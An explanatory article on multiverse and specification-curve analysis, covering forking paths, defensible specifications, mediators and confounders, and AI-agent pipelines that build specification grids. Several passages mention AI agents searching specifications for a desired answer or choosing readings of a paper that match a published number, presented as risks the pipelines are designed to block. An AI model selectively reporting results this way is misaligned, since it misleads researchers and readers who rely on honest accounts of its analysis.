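# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis by AI agents as a transparency safeguard

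## Why one reported result hides many possible ones

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run a set of defensible analyses on the same data and report every result, whereas an ordinary paper reports one or a few. A specification curve plots these results in order of size. Researchers developed both methods in the mid-2010s, when psychology was struggling with published findings that other laboratories could not reproduce. Since 2026, AI agents (language models that write and run code by themselves) have carried out such analyses for tens of dollars a paper. The aim is transparency, so that readers can see all the results and judge how far a conclusion depends on decisions that could reasonably have been made differently.

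Suppose a school district has maths scores for 400 pupils, half of whom were given a place in a tutoring programme by lottery. Before comparing the two halves, an analyst has to decide whether to keep pupils who changed school during the year, whether to adjust for last year's score, and whether to count a skipped question as wrong, ignore it, or drop the pupil. Each of these decisions is an *analysis choice*, a point with two or more *options* (many papers say "fork" or "researcher degree of freedom"). A *specification* is one complete analysis, with one option taken at every choice. This example has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications.

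The *estimand* is the exact quantity the analyst is trying to estimate, here the average difference that an offer of tutoring makes to the maths scores of all pupils in the lottery. An analyst who looks only at pupils who attended every session is estimating a different quantity, so a different answer doesn't mean the first result is fragile.

The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if tutoring had no effect and the assumptions of the test held. Most fields call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. If tutoring has no effect, an analyst who fixes one specification in advance will therefore still get a significant result, called a false positive, about 5% of the time.

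That figure holds for one analysis. Suppose the analyst runs all 12 and publishes whichever comes out significant. Choosing which analysis to publish because of its result is called *selective reporting*. If the 12 results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The real chance is lower because the analyses use mostly the same pupils, but it stays above 5% unless the specifications always agree. A reader who sees only the published p-value cannot tell how many others there were.

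### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be misleading even when a researcher runs a single test and had the hypothesis beforehand. They write the result of a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analysis choices, such as exclusions, codings, control variables, and which comparison to make. The p-value is valid if the researcher settles φ before seeing the data, but misleading if the researcher computes many versions and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were interested in a third case, T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result over imagined repetitions of the study, and that procedure includes the tests the researcher would have run on other data.

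Gelman and Loken give the example of a hypothesis that Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men are supposedly more ideological, but so would a pattern found only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. A researcher can see one of these patterns in the data, choose the matching test in good faith and never run another. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they did not try many analyses conclude that the problem does not apply to them. They added that this freedom to choose would do little harm if effects and samples were large and measurement was precise.

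Gelman and Loken admitted that it is awkward to fault a paper for analyses that nobody ran. One way to address this is to run those analyses.

### How far selection can move a result

Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, reanalyzed data from ten large replication projects in psychology. In each project, many laboratories had collected data under one protocol, with the analysis fixed in advance, and most projects had found an average effect close to zero. The projects covered 211 samples and 14 outcomes, or 294 studies counting each outcome in each sample separately. To see what could have happened without the fixed plan, the team listed other options for excluding participants and scoring questionnaires, kept the statistical models unchanged, and ran the combinations, between roughly 3,800 and 1.5 million specifications per study.

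In 70% of the studies, no specification gave a significant result in the predicted direction, so turning a null result into a significant one may be harder than the number of available analyses suggests. At least one specification did give such a result in the other 30%. That is still a lot, since a single test fixed in advance would do so only about 2.5% of the time if there were no effect.

The spread of estimates within a study was typically about 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, though in one laboratory it reached 1.27. The spread was hardly related to sample size. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues pooled the most significant result in the predicted direction from each laboratory, as a later literature review would, the average effect rose by 0.1 to 0.48 standard deviations for outcomes measured in those units. The largest increase was in a set of experiments on whether time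 pressure makes people more cooperative, where the pooled effect rose from −0.03, which is close to zero, to 0.45, a respectable effect in psychology. Standard corrections for publication bias did not fix this inflation.

These numbers probably understate what a determined analyst could do, because the team did not allow switching to a different outcome or adding control variables. The team also found that the choice that mattered most in one laboratory often mattered little in another, although both had followed the same protocol. This is a problem for multiverse analysis, because a multiverse describes one dataset and its pattern may not recur in new data.

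### The fertility study

The word "multiverse" in this sense comes from a 2016 reanalysis by Sara Steegen, Gelman and two other colleagues. They reanalyzed a 2013 study by Durante and colleagues that Gelman and Loken had already used as an example. The study reported that, at the fertile point of their cycle, single women were less religious and more inclined to vote for Barack Obama, while women in relationships were more religious and more inclined to vote for Mitt Romney. Its two surveys had 275 and 502 participants.

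Steegen's team kept the original statistical tests and varied only how the raw answers became a dataset. They found five analysis choices:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first survey, three in the second)
- who counts as single (three)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

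Where possible, the team took the options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original authors could hardly call them unreasonable. All five definitions of the fertile days came from those papers. The options produced 180 combinations for the first survey and 270 for the second. After removing 60 inconsistent combinations from each, the team had 120 and 210 specifications.

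| Outcome | Published p-value | Specifications with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | .012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second survey | .004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | .004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | .002 | 57% of 210 |

The first row is the most damaging because six percent is close to the share one would expect on average if fertility were unrelated to religiosity, and the published analysis was one of the seven. The rows near one half are harder to interpret. Steegen's team concluded that the data are inconclusive without strong arguments for particular options.

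The analysis also traced the problem to an ambiguous answer in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which might describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. For social attitudes, the effect was nearly always significant when analysts counted these women as single, as the original study had, and never when they counted them as being in a relationship. A better-worded question would have removed that choice and cut the two sets to 40 and 70 specifications. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data, stops them from choosing options based on the results. It would not have helped here, because they would still have picked one option arbitrarily and reported only that result.

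### The specification curve

A second line of work began with *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015). Simonsohn and colleagues also wanted researchers to report every reasonable specification, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not repeat one another. In the 1980s the economist Edward Leamer had proposed estimating a regression with every combination of control variables and trusting a relationship only if it was significant in all of them. Simonsohn and colleagues extended this beyond control variables to every decision about how to turn a hypothesis into a test, and they added a graph and a joint test of all the specifications.

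Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a 2014 paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The same journal then published four critical letters, each proposing a different analysis in which the effect vanished. Simonsohn's team identified five analysis choices, including which storms to leave out and what type of regression to use, and obtained 1,728 specifications.

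The upper part of a specification curve shows the estimates as dots, from lowest to highest. Marks below each dot show which options produced it, so a reader can see, for instance, that the negative estimates all come from one unusual combination. In the hurricane study, the estimated effect of a female name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Nearly all of the 1,728 specifications had the predicted sign, with only about 20 negative, but just 37 supported the original finding with a significant result. "Specification Curve Analysis" suggests that the journal would have done better to print one curve than a separate letter for each specification.

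### Many human analysts

In both lines of work, one team imagines what others might have done. Other researchers have given the same data to many teams. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference; 20 teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 1,253 models, about a quarter showed a significant effect in the predicted, negative direction and 16.9% showed a significant positive one. In finance, 164 teams in the #fincap project tested six hypotheses about market quality using trading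 records for European stock index futures. The middle half of their estimates of the change in market efficiency spanned 6.7 percentage points a year, about twice the spread implied by the typical team's standard error. In the immigration and finance projects, every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, so the teams had little reason to hunt for significant results.

Some of this spread may come from teams answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the immigration teams had two basic measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering matters as different as pensions, jobs and housing. The teams were testing several hypotheses, so they did not share an estimand. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but said they had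 wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a given hypothesis and some data that look suitable for it. That is a fair defence of their project, but the spread is still not a pure measure of arbitrary choices. The same is true of the spread in a multiverse that mixes estimands.

### What AI agents change

Projects like these take a lot of labour. Silberzahn and colleagues needed 20 months, and Breznau and colleagues had to coordinate 161 researchers. A multiverse analysis by one team is less work, but somebody still has to think of the options and write code that runs every combination, both of which an AI agent can do.

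An agent can also search through specifications for a researcher who wants a particular answer. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues modelled selective reporting and treated a search through every specification for the smallest p-value as the worst case, since a person would probably search more haphazardly. For that reason they also modelled someone who looks at only 100 results, and the bias was similar. An agent's thoroughness may therefore matter less than the effort it saves. A researcher no longer has to spend days trying out exclusion rules, when they might have doubts or a sceptical colleague might step in. The finished paper looks just like one whose author ran a single test.

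Agents also make it easy to report every result, because once an agent has run the specifications to find the best one, printing the rest takes almost no extra work. A reviewer or critic with access to the data can have an agent run the whole set even if the author doesn't.

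## What makes a specification defensible

The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications the analyst includes. Including poor specifications can hide a real effect among wrong estimates, and leaving out inconvenient ones can make a weak effect look robust. The researchers who developed the method agreed that only reasonable analyses belong in the set, but they defined "reasonable" differently.

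### Three definitions

Steegen's team, who reanalyzed the fertility study, built their multiverse from options they considered arbitrary, meaning that nobody could give a strong reason in advance for choosing one over another. They wanted to include every plausible option, even those that some researchers would rank second or third. They would fix a choice only where one option was clearly the best, but gave little guidance on how to judge that.

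A *defensible specification* meets three conditions from Simonsohn and colleagues: it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not repeat another specification. Without the last condition, trivial variants could fill the curve. For example, analysts often take the logarithm of a skewed variable, first adding a constant because zero has no logarithm. Running both log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) would count almost the same result twice, so only one of them should be included.

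Simonsohn and colleagues pictured the choice of specifications as a set of circles. Each researcher faces a huge, possibly infinite, space of specifications and draws one circle around the valid ones, then a smaller circle inside it around those that aren't redundant. An ordinary paper reports a dot in the inner circle, while a specification curve reports the whole inner circle. Another competent researcher may draw the circles differently.

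Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, proposed a stricter standard. They thought it wasn't enough for each option to be respectable by itself. Options in the same multiverse should also be interchangeable, so that before seeing the results an analyst would expect them to give the same answer apart from chance. They described three common ways for options to fail this test. One option may measure the concept better than another, the options may estimate different effects, or one may give a much less precise estimate, for example because it throws away half the sample. Del Giudice and Gangestad then sorted analysis choices into three types:

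- **Type E (equivalent).** The options should give practically the same answer, so all of them go into one multiverse.
- **Type N (non-equivalent).** Some options are better justified than others. The analyst keeps the better ones, and runs the rest separately if they are interesting for another reason.
- **Type U (uncertain).** The analyst can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspects that they differ without knowing which is better. The analyst examines each option separately, as exploration.

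All three definitions exclude plainly wrong analyses. They differ over options that are respectable but second best. Steegen's team would usually keep such an option, Del Giudice and Gangestad would usually drop it, and Simonsohn and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher who decides which specifications to include.

### A mediator in the grid

The clearest reason to care about equivalence is that two correct specifications can disagree because they estimate different things. Consider again the tutoring lottery with 400 pupils, and suppose the offer raises maths scores by 0.5 standard deviations on average. Suppose also that pupils with an offer practise for one extra hour a week at home, and that each weekly hour raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations. Practice is then a *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

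Let T be 1 for pupils with an offer and 0 for the others, let M be weekly hours of practice, and let Y be the maths score. Leaving out constants,

M = T + u

Y = 0.2T + 0.3M + e

where u and e stand for everything else that affects practice and scores. Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = 0.5T + 0.3u + e. A regression of Y on T alone therefore estimates 0.5, the *total effect* of the offer. A regression of Y on both T and M compares pupils who practise equally long, which removes the 0.3 that runs through practice and leaves 0.2, the *direct effect*.

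A school district deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs the total effect. A researcher who studies how tutoring works may want the direct effect, which is harder to estimate because the lottery makes the two groups comparable but doesn't determine who practises. If motivated pupils practise more and also score higher for reasons other than practice, u and e are correlated and the estimate of 0.2 will be biased.

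Suppose an analyst takes the 12 specifications from the original example and adds one more analysis choice, whether to control for practice. The *grid*, which is the set of all possible combinations of options, grows to 24 specifications. Suppose also that the other choices make no difference. Twelve estimates then centre on 0.5 and twelve on 0.2. Their average is 0.35, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

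The p-values also differ. If scores vary by one standard deviation within each group and practice by one hour, the standard error is 0.10 for the total effect and about 0.107 for the direct effect. An estimate of 0.5 is then five standard errors from zero, while an estimate of 0.2 is less than two, with a p-value of about .06. If every estimate equaled its expected value, the analyst would report that only half of the specifications were significant at the .05 level and that the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. This variation would come entirely from mixing two questions, since all 12 specifications that estimate the total effect agree, but a reader would probably conclude that the benefit of tutoring depends on arbitrary decisions.

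A multiverse tests how robust an answer is only if all its specifications share an estimand. A textbook chapter on specification curves, *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, likewise admits only specifications that test the same research question, and treats an analysis of a mediator as a follow-up question. In a 2018 draft that Del Giudice and Gangestad quote, Simonsohn and colleagues described analyses with and without certain control variables as "different answers to different questions". They had been less strict in their own hurricane example, where the control variables were one of the five analysis choices.

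Other researchers have built multiverses entirely out of control variables. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticize a 2015 analysis by Chirag Patel and colleagues, who tested each predictor of death with all 8,192 possible combinations of 13 control variables, including diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. Depending on the predictor, diabetes might be a mediator or a common cause that the analyst has to control for. In either case, adding or removing it should change the estimate, and that change doesn't mean the result is unstable.

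A recent dispute in political science was about the same issue. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe how Katrin Auspurg reanalyzed a set of multiverses that had seemed to show very large variability. Once Auspurg chose a clear estimand, many of the models that had produced much of the spread were no longer justified. Rohrer and colleagues do allow mixed estimands when the aim is to criticize a study. If the study's authors could have quietly switched estimands, a critic may want to show how that freedom could have changed the results. The spread then describes what the authors could have reported and shouldn't be read as uncertainty about the size of one effect.

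### Confounders and outlier rules

Control variables sometimes belong in a grid, and sometimes an analyst has to include them. Suppose there was no lottery and families signed their children up for tutoring. Last year's maths score might be a *confounder*, something that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. Say the pupils who signed up had scored 0.4 standard deviations higher last year, and a lead of one standard deviation last year is worth 0.75 this year. If tutoring again adds 0.5, a regression that leaves out last year's score will give 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8.

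This 0.8 correctly describes how far ahead the tutored pupils are, but unlike the 0.2 in the mediator example, it isn't an effect of tutoring, whether total, direct, or any other kind. Leaving out the confounder is an error, so the control belongs in every specification.

When a lottery assigns the treatment, analysts can defend either adjusting for last year's score or leaving it out. The two groups' average scores last year differ only by chance, so adjusting for them doesn't change the estimand and usually makes the estimate more precise. Simonsohn and colleagues' conditions would allow both versions. Del Giudice and Gangestad would keep only the adjusted version if the adjustment added a lot of precision. So whether adjusting for the same variable is required, optional or preferable depends on how the study assigned the treatment and whose definition the analyst follows.

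Outlier rules are usually easier to judge. An analyst might drop scores more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, or more than 3.5, and theory rarely favours either cutoff. The analysis estimates the same effect with either one, and should do so about equally well if only a handful of pupils are removed. Multiverse analysis is best suited to choices like this.

The analyst needs to check how many cases each exclusion rule removes. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention a study of social class and generosity in which the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on the exclusions. A result that is significant with 300 people could easily lose significance with 114, even if the excluded people were no different from the rest.

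### How bad options can hide an effect

A few poor options can leave most of a grid's specifications unjustified, because the grid includes every combination of options. Del Giudice and Gangestad give an example with five analysis choices and two options for each, only one of which is justified. Only one of the 32 specifications, or 3%, is then fully justified. With three options for each choice, it is one of 243, or 0.4%.

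They also simulated a study to show how this affects the results. In their data on 300 fictional people, inflammation has a standardized direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Four blood markers measure inflammation, one of them badly. Age is a confounder, pain is a mediator, and fatigue is a *collider*, which means that both inflammation and depression cause it. Controlling for a collider creates an association that isn't there otherwise. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to have another reason for being tired, such as depression, so inflammation and depression look negatively related.

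Del Giudice and Gangestad first imitated an analyst who includes every option. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, all 16 combinations of four control variables, and four ways of handling outliers into 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. Only 27% were significant at the .05 level, some positive and some negative. Anyone who went by the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

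Del Giudice and Gangestad then went through the analysis choices one at a time. They kept two ways of combining the markers and three outlier cutoffs, and let the assumed causes decide the control variables, which left six specifications. All six correctly left out fatigue and gave significant estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. The estimates fell short of 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. They also ran six more specifications for an analyst who wrongly believes that fatigue is a mediator and controls for it. Those estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01, and none was significant.

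The example somewhat favors their argument, since Del Giudice and Gangestad generated the data and knew the right answer. It shows that a careless grid can hide an effect, but not how often published grids do. They also admit that most investigators who looked at the full specification curve would have noticed that the sign of the effect depended on fatigue, so the summary figures were more misleading than the curve. Still, six specifications were more informative than 1,216, and they advise researchers to resist the feeling that a credible multiverse needs hundreds. That advice is worth remembering now that an AI agent can produce thousands at little cost.

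### Two measures of one concept

Many choices in real studies don't fit neatly into these types. One common case is a concept with several accepted measures. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, gives the example of scoring a behavioural task. Some researchers report the proportion of correct answers, while others report d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

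Suppose people must say whether each word in a test was on an earlier list, and half the words were. One person says yes to 80% of the old words (those on the list) and 20% of the new ones. Another says yes more readily, to 98% of the old words and 38% of the new ones. Both get 80% of the answers right, but their d′ scores are about 1.7 and 2.4, because d′ measures the ability to tell old words from new ones separately from the tendency to say yes.

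Short and colleagues call both memory sensitivity and overall accuracy defensible measures because a peer reviewer would accept either. They would not treat the two as equivalent in a study of memory sensitivity, because overall accuracy is a different concept. Including both is easier to justify if the claim is only that some training "improves performance". More measures fit a vaguer claim, so a large multiverse can be a sign that nobody has stated the claim precisely.

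Measures of the same concept can also differ in quality. If two concepts have a true correlation of 0.30, and a study measures one perfectly and the other with a single question that correlates 0.60 with it, poor measurement alone will lower the observed correlation to about 0.18. Averaging four such questions raises the 0.60 to 0.83 and the observed correlation to 0.25.

In a well-known 2019 multiverse on digital technology and teenagers' well-being, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski measured well-being with full questionnaires, single questions and every combination of questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full questionnaire, with 25 questions, has a reliability of about .80, while a single question from it has a reliability of about .14. (Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is signal rather than noise.) By the usual formula, the association found with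 a single question would be only about 40% as large as with the full questionnaire. Orben and Przybylski's multiverse contained more than 15,000 of these shortened measures. A researcher with the full questionnaire seems to have little reason to use them, except to show what somebody else could have reported.

### Methods that have lost their standing

It is also hard to judge whether a specification is defensible when its method was standard at the time of the study but statisticians have criticized it since. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on multiverse analysis in computational social science, points out that the original authors lack the "second-mover advantage" of those who reanalyze their work. Critics can always choose from newer and better methods.

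Whether a multiverse should include the original study's method depends on what the multiverse is for. Steegen's team kept the original authors' split of women into high-fertility and low-fertility groups, although they knew that many statisticians object to cutting a continuous measure in two. This was reasonable because they wanted to know what those authors might have reported, but it would be a poor way to find out whether fertility affects politics. Rohrer and colleagues say researchers with that aim could improve the study itself, for example by measuring fertility on a continuous scale, which doesn't require a multiverse.

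Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*, would consider including inferior methods that are common in a field if the aim is transparency, to see how much these affect the conclusions. When testing whether an effect is robust, the options should be as equivalent as possible. For an old paper, it is probably sensible to run two sets of analyses, one with methods acceptable at the time and one with methods acceptable now, and to report them separately. An effect that appears only in the older set may be informative about the literature, but it is weak evidence for the claim.

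### Experts who disagree about causes

The hardest case is a disagreement about what causes what, because the choice of control variables depends on it. In the depression example, one expert might think that depression causes fatigue, which makes fatigue a collider, and so would never control for it. Another might think that fatigue causes depression, which makes fatigue a mediator of the effect of inflammation, and so would control for it to estimate the direct effect.

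More data of the same kind may not settle this. Different causal assumptions sometimes predict different patterns among the variables that an analyst can test, but Del Giudice and Gangestad's two versions predict the same pattern. Ghosh argues more generally, in *Specification-robust Causal Inference*, that the data can't show which of several plausible sets of control variables is valid. A set is valid if, among people with the same values on those variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how each person would fare with it or without it. The data can't show this because nobody observes the same person both ways.

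Both experts can defend their own specification, but at least one of them is wrong. Combining both specifications in one grid and reporting that half the results are significant would therefore be misleading. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend a separate multiverse for each causal theory, as in their two sets of six. Readers can then see that the outlier rule hardly matters and that fatigue matters a great deal, so researchers know what to study next.

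Separate multiverses quickly become unwieldy. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common, since social scientists are often unsure of the causal structure. Three independent disputes about whether to control for a variable would already require eight multiverses, and each adds work for authors and readers. Short and colleagues, who come from fields with different habits, report that researchers still disagree about control variables. Some see varying them as a useful check, especially in observational studies, where confounding is the main worry. Short and colleagues would allow this within one multiverse when the aim is to compare theories, but suggest separate multiverses when the aim is to test one result.

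### Whether researchers can agree on a multiverse

Rohrer and colleagues doubt that multiverse analysis helps much by removing the need to agree on a single best analysis, because researchers still have to agree on which analyses to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad's types may be sensible in theory, they say, but applying them takes knowledge of both the subject and statistics, and people differ in both. An analyst without a preregistered plan could also call options equivalent or not depending on which answer helps the result. Even if everyone is honest, "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse". Agreeing on a multiverse would then be no easier than agreeing on one analysis, and might be harder, since a critic has to examine hundreds of specifications that may each have a different flaw.

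Researchers who disagree about which analytic decisions are defensible can reach different conclusions from the same datasets, as research on teenagers and technology shows. Orben and Przybylski concluded from their specification curves that any association between adolescents' digital technology use and well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their decisions, ran their own specification curves on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The results differ partly because the estimands differ, since social media use among girls is a narrower subject than digital technology use among adolescents. But the two multiverse analyses did not settle the argument, and readers still had to choose between them.

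Simonsohn and colleagues expected specification curves to show what researchers disagree about, but didn't promise that the curves would end arguments over which specifications are defensible. Two researchers may consider nearly the same specifications defensible but report different ones, in which case the disagreement disappears once both report all of them. If they agree on few defensible specifications, they should argue about theory and method.

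Critics can sometimes show that a claim is fragile without settling which specifications are defensible. The critics of the hurricane paper disagreed with its authors about which storms to leave out and how to treat property damage. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even if the authors were right on both points, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect nonsignificant. A sceptic can often do the same by accepting an author's set of defensible specifications and checking the others in it. This answers Rohrer and colleagues' objection for claims that fail by their own authors' standards, but it doesn't help when a result holds in every specification one researcher considers defensible and fails in every specification another does.

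Another reply is to take the decision away from any single team. Heyman and colleagues propose doing this in four steps. First, the organizers state the research question and the purpose of the multiverse. Second, they collect options from published papers and from a survey that asks experts how they would analyze such data, without having them do the analysis. Third, they merge the answers into a list of analysis choices and remove combinations that make no sense. Fourth, experts, some of whom may have answered the survey, mark each option as appropriate or not and rank the appropriate ones. The organizers can use these ratings to build the final set in several ways, such as running only each expert's favourite specification. AI agents can also serve as raters.

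This makes it harder for one person to shape the multiverse around a result, though the choice of experts still matters. Heyman and colleagues warn that a handful of close colleagues could introduce bias, while an open call could attract people who know less about the subject. Their survey also has experts judge whether each option is appropriate, not whether two appropriate options are interchangeable. If most memory researchers approved of both the proportion correct and d′, a multiverse based on their ratings would mix two different concepts.

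Short and colleagues deal with this by separating the two questions. The analyst first asks whether each complete specification could pass peer review if it were the only analysis in a paper. The test covers whole specifications because options that are fine individually can clash. For instance, a strict outlier rule and a complicated statistical model may both be acceptable, but using them together on a small sample may not be. The specifications that pass form a *defensible multiverse*, which is enough to show how much results vary across the methods a field uses. To test one effect, the analyst may then keep only the specifications that are equivalent by some stated criterion, such as measuring the same concept, which gives a *principled multiverse*.

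Short and colleagues don't claim that this removes judgement. Researchers disagree about whether two analyses can ever be equivalent, and some prefer a sliding scale to Del Giudice and Gangestad's three types. Someone also has to choose the criterion and decide how close is close enough, and they can abuse those decisions just as they can any other analysis choice. Short and colleagues therefore ask analysts to preregister the procedure and to record every combination they reject, with the reason. A critic can then put the rejected specifications back and see whether the conclusion changes.

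## Agents that list the specifications before any result is seen

Until recently, a person had to think of every option in a multiverse analysis, and software helped only with combining them. Without special tools, someone running the 12 tutoring specifications can copy a script 12 times or write one script full of nested if-statements. Both approaches become hard to check once there are hundreds of specifications.

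*Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that solves this problem. The analyst writes the shared code once and marks the places where the options differ, and the program generates a separate script for each combination. One small example has two cutoffs for excluding data and two types of statistical model. Only one type, the Bayesian model, needs a further choice between two probability distributions, so the program generates 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 scripts, not 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The analyst can also rule out combinations whose options contradict each other, like the 60 that Steegen's team removed for each fertility survey.

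Two packages for the statistical language R do similar work. *Create 'multiverse analysis' in R*, by Sarma and Kay, presents the multiverse package as a replacement for nested if-statements. The package lets an analyst declare the options inside ordinary R code. With the simpler specr package, the analyst lists possible outcomes, predictors, control variables and models, and a function forms every combination. *Specification curve analysis*, a textbook chapter, applies specr to a small study of whether being called a tomboy is related to the relative length of two fingers, a rough marker of testosterone before birth. Three measures (right hand, left hand or the average), two scales (logarithmic or not) and four sets of control variables give 24 specifications. The result is significant in all eight specifications that use the right hand and in none of the other sixteen.

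That takes only a few lines of code, but specr can't suggest a fourth way to measure fingers. *Code availability is not enough* (Zhang and Peng, 2026) describes a method partway between these packages and agents. A person still proposes the options, but in plain sentences, and a language model writes the code. The paper's example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income. One file records each decision with its purpose and reason, for instance that the last step uses a geometric mean because it penalizes uneven development. A reader who would have chosen differently lists alternatives in a second file. Counting the original choices, one alternative for combining the two education measures and two for the last step give 2 × 3 = 6 analyses.

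This lets readers who don't program ask what would have happened under other choices. In Zhang and Peng's procedure, an agent runs each script and repairs it until it finishes without an error message. That catches crashes, but a script can finish without errors and still carry out the wrong option. Such a mistake is hard to detect in a reader's alternative because there is no published number to compare the result with.

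### From the published estimate to a grid

In two studies, Gao and Xiao had agents propose the options as well. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tested the method on ten papers from a management journal whose authors had deposited their data and code. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a longer version to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments (events, such as new state laws, that affect some firms and not others). The agents found the authors' data for only eight of these papers and had to rebuild most of the datasets from the original databases.

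In both studies, the agents list the options, rate them and fix the statistical test before any agent estimates an alternative specification. An agent that had already seen results could do what Gelman and Loken described in human researchers, and settle in good faith on the options that fit the pattern. Each step therefore goes to a fresh agent, and no agent checks its own work. These are the main roles:

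| Agent | Job | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data builder (finance study) | Rebuilds the dataset | Estimate the effect under study |
| Reproducer | Recreates the published estimate | Pick the reading of the paper that comes closest to the published number |
| Reproduction auditor (finance study) | Looks for errors when the estimate is off | Search for a specification that comes closer |
| Lister | Lists analysis choices and options | Judge the options or see their ratings |
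| Validator | Rates the options, picks the grid, fixes the test | Wait for grid results before deciding |
| Implementer | Writes and runs the script | Swap in a different option or test |
| Code reviewer | Checks the script | Edit it |
| Reporter | Writes the report | Type in a number by hand |

An agent first records which estimate is the paper's main one, and a person (in the ten-paper study) or another agent (in the finance study) reviews that record. The reproducer then tries to recreate the estimate. In the ten-paper study, which used the authors' own data, all ten reproductions matched the published estimates up to rounding or very nearly so. In the finance study, a reproduction passed if it differed from the published number by no more than 10%, or by no more than rounding could explain. The reproducer missed this target for 271 of the 324 papers.

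Those 271 papers went to the reproduction auditor. Methods sections are often ambiguous, so an agent could report selectively by trying different readings until its estimate matched the published one. To prevent this, the auditor has to write down each suspected error, with the evidence for it, before estimating its effect. It found errors that were more than minor in 24 papers, 14 of which then passed. If it finds no error, the pipeline builds the grid around its own estimate, and the report records the gap between that estimate and the published one.

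The next agent, the lister, is instructed to include options it suspects are wrong and to tie each option to a variable or file so that someone can run it. For each of the ten papers, it listed between 138 and 266 options across 10 to 28 analysis choices.

A *validator*, an agent that did not propose the options, then grades each one as valid, questionable or invalid, using a written rubric based on Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions. Controlling for something the treatment affects, such as hours of practice in the tutoring example, is normally invalid. The validator grades the authors' own options the same way. In the finance study, the validators graded 69,189 options and found 52% valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid. Questionable options can still enter the grid, with a flag.

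Some options change the estimand, such as a ten-year window in a paper about short-term effects. The validator marks these, and they don't count towards the *support share*, which is the share of specifications that have the published sign and are statistically significant. Gao and Xiao set the significance cutoff at p < .10 in the finance study and p < .05 in the ten-paper study.

If one agent both listed and rated the options, it could omit those it would have rated poorly without leaving a record. Two agents leave a record of each rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, which Short and colleagues also ask of human analysts. The separation does less to prevent shared blind spots, because the lister and the validator in both studies were separate sessions of the same model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

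The validator then selects the four to eight choices it considers most consequential and combines their remaining options into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications. A script confirms that every option has a rating and a reason and that the grid is within these limits.

### Fixing the test in advance

The validator also has to settle the *designated inference*, the method for computing standard errors and p-values throughout the grid. Suppose ten states pass a law and the data cover thousands of firms. Firms in the same state share a local economy, so a method that treats them as independent tests of the law will give standard errors that are too small.

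The right method depends on what was treated and how the treatment was assigned. In one of the finance experiments, a regulator lifted short-selling rules for every third stock on a list. For this experiment the validator usually chose *randomization inference*, which repeatedly draws a new set of treated stocks by the original rule and counts how often the redrawn treatment gives an estimate as large as the real one. For state laws it usually chose a *wild cluster bootstrap*. This method multiplies the part of the outcome that the model doesn't explain by a random number, often 1 or −1, that is the same for every firm in a state. It then re-estimates the model, and repeats both steps many times to see how much the estimate varies by chance. The finance study used the bootstrap for 168 papers and randomization inference for 65.

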